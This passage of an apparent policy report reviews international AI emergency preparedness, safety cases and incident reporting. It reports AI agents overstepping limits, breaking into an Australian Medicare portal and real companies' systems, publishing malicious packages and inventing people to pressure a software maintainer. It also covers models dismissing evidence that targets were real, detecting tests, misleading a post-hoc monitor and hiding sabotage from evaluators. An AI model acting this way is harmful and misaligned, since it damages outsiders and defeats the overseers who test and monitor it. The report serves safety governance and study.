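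China comes closest to the Venice idea of a model register. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) explains that, since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But the assessment mainly covers matters such as "core socialist values", discrimination and individual rights, so a regulator may not learn whether a registered model could help someone attack a power grid.

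New York will register companies rather than models. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. In an emergency, the contact details might be the most useful part.

The EU asks for more disclosure. Before putting a model on the market, developers who follow its code send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and what they have done about them. They also sort capabilities into risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might go beyond the highest tier, so that authorities can plan ahead.

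This is close to a system of tripwires, except that the companies set the tiers themselves. In California, too, large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks and follow their own published framework. They may change the framework if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Venice signatories wanted states to agree on a minimum for everyone, but these laws let each company change its own thresholds.

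Voluntary promises have proved even less firm. At the Seoul summit, 20 companies, three of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, which is an argument for common tripwires that would bind them all.

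### AI in China's emergency planning

The Chinese government has gone furthest in treating AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. In February 2025 it listed AI security incidents in its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as requiring monitoring and prevention. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

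A national standards committee, TC260, has worked out some of the details in guidelines for generative AI services, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Under the guidelines, service providers should monitor their systems continuously, respond quickly to incidents, and review their response afterwards.

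Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, still consider the system underdeveloped. Chinese rules already require incident reporting, but most of these rules cover harmful content and ordinary security failures. The researchers want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures at each threshold. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that offers a model for this. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, much like the Venice scheme.

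The official Chinese idea of a catastrophe is also similar to the American one. Zhang and colleagues take it to mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and find this consistent with both the top level in China's disaster relief plan and SB 53. A common definition of an AI emergency may therefore be possible. But the system Zhang and colleagues describe is domestic, and China is not a member of the network, so it has no channel there for sending warnings to the members or receiving warnings from them.

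### What a working plan would contain

Most research on AI emergencies concerns loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide the work of handling such incidents into detection, escalation and containment in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

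Loss of control is difficult to detect because governments have not agreed on how to define it or which signs come before it. They also depend largely on developers' own tests, with little independent checking. Detection is even harder for open-source models because anyone can modify them unobserved. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition, better benchmarks and the tracking of computing resources. The network's guidance contributes to better benchmarks.

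Escalation means deciding when a problem needs outside help, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for this anywhere. Gomez and colleagues have since tried to set some. An official assesses an incident against eight criteria, including whether AI caused it, how severe the harm is and whether containing it requires other countries' help. The result is "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support, or "discard".

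Two features of the scheme would fill gaps in current laws. First, some events would lead straight to escalation even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. This idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox. Second, officials would count small incidents with the same cause together. EU rules already require banks to do this with computer failures, but SB 53 defines a catastrophe by what happens in "a single incident".

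The researchers tried the scheme on ten incidents, which it sorted into five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". It worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. But it discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though help with such weapons is one of the immediate triggers, so the outcome probably depends heavily on what officials can establish about AI's role at the time. The scheme also fails for continuous harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on large numbers of users, which would trigger it either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes in the rate of these harms. Ten cases on paper are a small test, but the governments in the network have not published even a draft of such criteria.

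Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies put most of their effort into prevention and neglect planning for when it fails, because a company that prepares to coordinate with others bears the costs itself while everyone shares the benefits. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments tell each other in advance which signals would make them act and how they would decide. This would achieve part of the purpose of the Venice tripwires without requiring a treaty.

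Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) adds proposals for diplomatic back-channels, like the Cold War "red phones", and for better ways for companies to share information with governments, because the companies hold most of the data on what their models can do and how they fail. Chatham House also recommends ready-made protocols that existing international organisations could activate without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. This would avoid some of the questions about legal form and voting that the Venice signatories left open, though each organisation could act only within its own mandate.

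Containing a runaway AI system depends on acting quickly. A developer can restrict access to its model, and a company that rents out computing power can cut off the machines running the system. Somani and colleagues warn that these measures may fail if the system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. A contingency plan comes too late for the impossible cases, but earlier investment in resilience helps by leaving an AI system fewer targets to attack. The Venice signatories wrote about detecting and responding to incidents but did not mention this kind of investment.

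Finally, those involved need practice. Somani and colleagues recommend regular training exercises for developers, and RAND has run a crisis simulation for government, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players took the roles of the most senior American security officials and had to recommend a response to a loss-of-control crisis. RAND ran the scenario four times, always from the point of view of one government. An international plan would need similar rehearsals with several governments at once. The network's members have organised three joint exercises so far, but all three tested AI models rather than the members' ability to respond together.

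## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about cross-border response?

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute discovered that agents they were training or testing had attacked outsiders' computer systems, sometimes in other countries. The governments in the network had no agreed way to warn each other. The known damage was small, but the incidents can be used to test what the arrangements proposed in Venice would have changed.

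The public first heard of such a case on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their own records for similar events.

| | Medicare portal | Claude intrusions | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | One in January, three from April onwards | 25–28 July |
| Discovery | By 12 August | 24 July; the January case in August | 28 July |
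| Notice to those affected | 10 September | 27 July for the first three | GitHub before 4 August |
| Notice to an affected government | 10 September | None reported | None reported |
| Publication | 24 September | 30 July and September | 4 August |
| Known legal duty to give notice | None | None | None |

### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. When that failed, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. An Associated Press report, carried as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach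 of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), puts the breach in July, but this is probably a mistake, since the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page also gives June.

The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive".

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not write to the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred. It wanted to finish its investigation first, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and other outlets.

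The email went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found it about 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. On 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing in the email.

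Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

No AI law appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reporting laws in force in California and the EU require reports to officials in those jurisdictions, and Australia does not expect to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation until 2027. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

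### The intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity test runs two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs. In three incidents, Claude models were asked to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. They were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

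The model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. That was far quicker than OpenAI's notice to Australia, although the earliest of the three intrusions dated from April. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August, while Anthropic was collecting records for the independent evaluator METR. By September Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

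In its July account, Anthropic lists Irregular, the affected organisations and the software registry among those it notified, but it lists no government. It also does not name the victims' countries, so it is unclear whether these intrusions crossed a border. The malicious package could have crossed one, because anyone in the world can download software from a public registry.

### The British institute's own test

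On 28 July, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the data to a cybersecurity challenge that the institute had run 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

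AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so this was not an escape. It stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, and worked with the company to inform the users the agent had contacted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

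According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which relays a Reuters report, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer about the code. A bystander in the United States therefore helped stop an attack that came from a British government test. AISI also contacted other affected parties, but does not mention telling the American government.

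An earlier warning might have prevented this incident. By 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. The incident at AISI, which mostly involved the same model, began the next day, but Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July. If developers had been required to immediately alert every institute testing their models, a warning could have reached AISI just in time. Anthropic may have warned AISI privately, although AISI does not mention it. A warning also might have changed nothing. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had been public since 21 July, and AISI still left its agents online. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

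### Any role for the network?

No public evidence shows that the network helped in any of these cases. AISI describes its work with GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR but does not mention the network, even though Britain coordinates the network. Members may have talked privately, but in the Medicare case the network cannot have given Australia its first warning, because Australia's own AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear.

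The British case did produce a method for sharing sensitive evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers on each side read the full records of the incident, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI also agreed to share the records with METR for an independent review. The network's institutes could use similar terms to study an incident together, though governments may be more reluctant than a company to show each other their security failures.

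### The Medicare breach under the Venice scheme

The table applies the Venice scheme to the Medicare breach, filling in details that the signatories left open. It lists actual events with their real dates, but the deadlines and effects are conjecture. The deadlines for incident reports come from New York (72 hours) and California (15 days).

| Measure | What it would have required | By when | Probable effect |
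|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | OpenAI enters the model in an American register | Before internal use | Very little |
| Disclosure | OpenAI tells American officials what the model can do and which safeguards it lacks | Before the agent goes online | Perhaps tighter controls |
| Tripwire | OpenAI stops the agent at its first attempt to enter a system without permission | 18 June | Possibly no breach |
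| Incident report | OpenAI informs the American authority, which informs Australia | 15 to 27 August | Australia learns two to four weeks sooner |
| Contingency plan | Both governments name contacts who are always on duty and agree whom to alert | Before June | Australia responds within a day or two of the notice |

Registration would have helped the least. The model was for internal use only, so a register of released models would not have included it. Even a complete register would have shown American officials only that the model existed.

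Disclosure might have led an official to ask why a model without the usual safeguards had access to the internet. But the official would also have needed the power to require changes, which the American institute does not have.

In theory, the tripwire looks like the most useful of the proposals. The agent's failed attempt to get into the Institute of Health and Welfare would have set it off before the agent got into the Medicare portal. But a tripwire works only if a person or software is watching at the time, and OpenAI found the breach only in a later review of billions of runs. Monitoring software can also miss attacks. Anthropic found that a monitor that read models' reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, though.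 The Venice signatories were worried about catastrophes, so governments might also have set the threshold too high for an intrusion into health statistics to trigger a response.

An incident report would have come too late to prevent anything, because the deadline would have started only once OpenAI discovered the breach, about eight weeks after it happened. The report would also have gone to American officials first, and Australia would have depended on them to pass it on.

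The benefit of a contingency plan is the easiest to estimate, because the delays it would have addressed are on record. Services Australia first asked for details twelve days after OpenAI's email. A phone line staffed day and night and a list of people to alert could have prevented most of that delay. However, the delay occurred within the Australian government, which could improve how it handles such warnings without an international agreement.

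With both incident reporting and a contingency plan, Australian officials might have started working with OpenAI about a month earlier. The delay probably made little difference in this case, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access. It could have mattered a great deal if an agent had still been inside the system.

### The case for ordinary security

Many of those involved would look for remedies within companies and countries rather than across borders. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, have likewise argued that ordinary security practice and national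 law can deal with such failures. On this view, developers should isolate their test environments, potential victims should secure their systems, and governments should enforce the laws they already have.

The facts support much of this. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. AISI had chosen to let its agents go online, and it recommends standard security measures as the most effective protection for other organisations. Marles said the Medicare data "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence".

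But containment does not explain why the models attacked. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as intended. It revised this view in September after finding that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

AISI (2026) published a similar investigation in October. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the British incident in a simulation and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked even though, when asked separately, they answered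 that this would harm real people. A model may suspect that such a replay is a simulation, and the researchers left out another model, GPT-6 Astra, for this reason.

These findings make isolation more important during tests, because developers cannot count on a model to stop itself. But isolation is of limited use once an agent's job requires the internet, as ordinary tasks like the Medicare agent's research on public spending do. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, but nobody had told the Medicare agent to do so either.

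National law can reach a foreign developer, at least if the developer values that country's market. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese said the company had dealt constructively with the government since the breach became public. A smaller country might have less leverage, and Australia could pressure OpenAI only after learning of the breach.

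The case for cross-border reporting is therefore stronger than the case for the rest of the Venice scheme. The Australian government had not detected the intrusion, and neither had the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July. All three depended on a developer to tell them. Such warnings could become routine without a treaty. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, an independent body with members from industry, research and government that would collect incident reports in confidence and promptly inform those affected. But it would set requirements only for its members, so a developer that didn't join could still wait months before warning anyone.

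## How much of the safety assurance framework did the institutes adopt?

The institutes adopted the framework's testing but almost none of its obligations. Under the second Venice proposal, developers would have to prove to their national authorities that their models are safe, with stricter proof for more capable models. The network's members have agreed on what a good risk assessment looks like, but not on who has to produce one or what should happen after a bad result. Some members have gone further on their own. The EU can now restrict a model's access to its market, and in June 2026 the United States used export controls to force two models offline.

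### From red line to release

The framework builds on the five red lines the scientists had agreed on in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets limits on self-copying, power-seeking and help with weapons, and rules out systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. The fifth line, on deception, concerns systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross the other four.

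The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers. The scientists in Venice then worked out steps for meeting it, which Gardels reprints. In the official IDAIS text, developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross the red lines.

The signatories want early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model may be close to a red line, because waiting until it reaches one would be too late. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer should submit a "high-confidence safety case" showing that the system's design makes harm unlikely. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case should also cover the company itself, including its incentives and who is accountable for what.

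Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a developer typically writes a safety case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and it goes to a decision-maker such as a regulator or the company's board. A safety case is an argument about one system in one setting, whereas the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish are company-wide policies.

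The signatories also want states to require regular testing and independent audits before release. The auditors would need enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. For models above the thresholds, states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. This approval would give outsiders their clearest chance to stop a project, but the signatories make it optional. They use stronger language elsewhere, saying that developers "must" demonstrate safety and states "should" mandate audits.

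After release, the developer or the authorities would keep monitoring the model. Automated run-time checks would confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and would safely shut the model down if someone used it in a setting the case did not cover. National frameworks could differ, but states should work towards recognising each other's.

### One model's path through the framework

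Suppose a company is training a coding model called Heron. (Heron and all the numbers are fictional.) Its national authority has set a threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it breaks into a simulated company network without human help in at least one of ten attempts. In March, Heron fails all ten. The company reports the result and continues training.

In June Heron succeeds four times. This is close enough to the red line for the authority to demand a safety case, although it does not prove that Heron could rob a real bank, where staff watch the network.

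The company argues that Heron will not cause serious losses if customers can use it only through the company's own servers. It claims that a filter blocks requests for help with attacks, a second system looks for attacks the filter missed, and nobody outside the company can copy the model's weights. Each claim needs evidence. For the filter, the company reports that thirty hired hackers spent a month trying to get past it and failed.

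The auditors read the logs, interview the engineers, and find that the hackers wrote only in English. The independent experts therefore reject the safety case. The company repeats the exercise in twelve languages, fixes two weaknesses, and gets approval in September.

Before every session, a run-time check confirms that the filter is working. In November a customer connects Heron to the controls of a power station. The safety case covered using Heron only to write code, so the check shuts the model down. A second country has let Heron onto its market without repeating the whole review, because it recognises the first country's framework.

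The Venice Proposals leave others to decide how many successful attacks should count as a warning, how low a "low probability of harm" must be, and who chooses the independent experts.

### What the network agreed on

The members adopted the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) at their launch in San Francisco. They want risk assessments to have six qualities:

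- **Actionable:** an assessment should lead directly to measures against the risk, for example by comparing the risk with a level of tolerance set beforehand.
- **Transparent:** assessors should be as open as possible about methods and results, while protecting sensitive information.
- **Comprehensive:** they should use a variety of methods and connect their estimates to real harms, including the effects of adopting AI on a large scale.
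- **Multistakeholder:** they should consider the views of companies, academics, civil society and government, and involve social scientists as well as engineers.
- **Iterative:** they should repeat the assessment at regular intervals, before and after release.
- **Reproducible:** they should document their work so that independent evaluators can repeat it.

Much of this is compatible with the Venice framework. A tolerance level set in advance could serve as an early-warning threshold, and the members also want monitoring after release. But they write only that risk tolerance "can be defined in advance", and they have not since published any common levels. They also "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments" in line with international and domestic frameworks.

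An institute could produce an assessment with all six qualities and conclude that Heron was dangerous. The company could still release the model, and neither the company nor the institute would have acted against the joint statement. The company could also release Heron if the institute had never tested it. Under the Venice framework, a developer without a convincing safety case would not have met its obligation, so missing evidence would count against the developer.

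The members had good reason to start with methods, since most of their institutes could not require anything of developers. Common assessment standards would also make it easier for one country to trust another's safety review, but they would not require such reviews.

### What Britain, the United States and the EU can require

| | Must the developer take part? | Who judges the evidence? | Can officials stop a release? |
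|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | No | The institute reports what it finds, and the developer decides what to do | No |
| American testing agreements | No | CAISI and other agencies evaluate the model, and the developer decides what to do | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for early access | Not under the order, but the government has used export controls |
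| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, though it can comply without following the code | The developer first, then the Commission | Yes, by restricting access to the EU market |

Britain has done the most visible work on safety cases, but that work has been research. UK AISI announced in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that it would write "sketches" of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then. A sketch lays out the argument and the evidence it would need, with guesses where nobody has yet done the experiments. The institute's partners included two leading AI companies and several research organisations.

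The institute uses these sketches to find out what researchers still need to learn. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says they help to identify gaps in the measures for keeping an AI system under control. Its staff can then build tests for the capabilities that would defeat those measures. The agenda, as quoted in Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, lists safety cases under "Conceptual Research" and says they help the institute prioritise its empirical work. This is useful preparation for the Venice scheme, but it does not oblige any developer to submit a safety case.

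The institute describes itself as an "independent technical partner to labs" and cannot compel them to cooperate. In September 2026 Anthropic, which had worked with the institute before, declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern within the British government.

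The American system is also formally voluntary. CAISI announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model can do. The Venice auditors would need this kind of access, but its purpose under the American system is to encourage "voluntary product improvements".

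President Trump added a threshold in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026. Agencies must develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then determines which models qualify. Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

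This comes close to an early-warning threshold, because officials examine a model more closely once it reaches a certain level of capability. But the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, and because the benchmarks are classified, scientists and most foreign governments cannot judge whether it is set at the right level. Developers also do not have to prove anything. Trump specified that the section creating this scheme does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

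The companies that met officials at the White House in August agreed to the resulting framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the government had still not published the framework on 10 September.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently, while federal agencies still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, but adding another review would take extra time. This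 would bring the American system closer to the independent review the Venice signatories wanted, though it would remain voluntary.

### The Fable 5 episode

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could take a model off the market anyway. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

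On 12 June the government placed both versions under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

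Anthropic considered the problem minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but still trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

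In effect, Anthropic had to satisfy its national authorities before it could put the model back on sale, much as the Venice signatories had proposed. But the review came after the model was first released. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for how serious such a bypass must be before they act, and it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

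Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety review, because they restrict who can use a model without establishing whether it is safe. In this case they shut out the citizens of every other country in the network. An American developer could in principle have kept serving American customers with a model that the US government thought too dangerous for Britain or Japan.

### Binding rules in the EU

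Of these systems, only the EU's includes a legal power designed to restrict AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

The risk report that developers send to the AI Office under the code of practice is probably the closest thing to a compulsory safety case in any of the three systems. But the EU has no approval procedure like the one in Heron's story. The developer can release the model once it has submitted its report, and it is up to the Commission to intervene. The Venice signatories wanted the option of expert approval before further training as well, when a model may be months from release.

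Before its new powers began, the Commission also depended on developers' cooperation. On 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model, launched in April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Mutual recognition is still a long way off. According to UK AISI, Britain agreed in May 2026 to deepen its institute's partnership with Australia's and issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June. Such partnerships could help governments trust each other's tests. But a British test result, an American designation based on secret benchmarks and a report to the AI Office differ so much that it is hard to see what recognising one in place of another would mean.

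### Is testing really so coarse?

The Venice signatories wanted safety cases because testing "only gives us a coarse-grained understanding of a model". A test covers a limited number of situations, and people will use the model in many others. Research since then has strengthened their argument by showing that models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

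*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The detector scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt comes from a test, though this does not prove that the models use it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extends the evidence to 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

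Evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. This is only a correlation, and a suspicious-looking request might prompt both the remark and the refusal. But in other experiments, when researchers altered the models' internal representation of being tested, the models complied with harmful requests at a different rate.

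The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 look more like the second case, since the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real. An institute therefore cannot correct for the error by lowering every safety score by a few points.

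UK AISI found a related problem when it gave models a work history in which they had already reasoned about sabotaging a task. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match the work it presented, compared with 5–8% for two other Claude models. The institute does not know why. An evaluator who looked only at the finished work could easily have judged it harmless. This behaviour is close to the Beijing red line on deception, and a model that crossed that line could make tests for the other four red lines unreliable.

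More realistic tests help to some extent. UK AISI built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often than with an existing tool. However, awareness of being tested is harder to detect when a model does not mention it. The network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, July 2026), describes measuring such unstated awareness as an open line of research. It advises evaluators to report any awareness they observe and discuss how it might affect the results.

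The Venice claim is strongest for tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of ability are somewhat more reliable, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks, although it might hide one it has.

### Would a safety case be any better?

A sceptic could reply that safety cases have the same weakness, because developers base them mainly on evaluations. If Heron behaved well only because it recognised the tests, a safety case built on those tests would be wrong too, and its careful structure might lead people to trust it too much.

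In 2024 UK AISI thought that existing models could not pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to argue that they were safe. An argument that the model cannot do the harmful thing is the simplest kind of safety case. It no longer works for cyberattacks, because models have broken into real systems. A developer now has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model is not inclined to attack. Evaluation awareness weakens evidence about a model's inclinations more than it weakens other evidence.

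But a safety case has an advantage over a list of test scores, because the developer has to write down its assumptions, for instance that Heron behaves the same way with customers as in tests, and the auditors can challenge them. A safety case can also use evidence that depends less on the model's good behaviour. One option is to assume that the model is hostile and have a team of experts try to defeat the controls around it. If they fail, this is some evidence that the controls would work even against a model that had deceived its testers, provided the experts are at least as good at attacking as the model.

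Some developers already write documents of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview might cause harm and presents evidence from the company's experience with earlier models, its monitoring of training, and tests of abilities such as keeping secrets. But Anthropic chose what to include, and no American law required it to convince an authority before releasing the model.

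A more serious difficulty is that it may be impossible to write a convincing safety case for the models that most worried the Venice signatories. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that full cases were "not yet possible" for risks such as loss of control in significantly more advanced systems. Its alignment team has since written that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks (UK AISI). A government that applied the Venice standard strictly would therefore have to block such models until the science improved. The signatories would probably accept this, since they put the burden of proof on developers, but a government that wants its own companies to lead in AI has a strong reason to stick to testing.

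## What became of independent international verification?

Independent verification is still mostly a research project. Under the third Venice proposal, governments and others would fund the development of methods that let states check developers' safety claims and, later, each other's. Researchers have since designed many such methods and started building a few. The network's members have concentrated on testing models, and the research funding they announced at the network's launch was for a different subject.

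### What the scientists proposed

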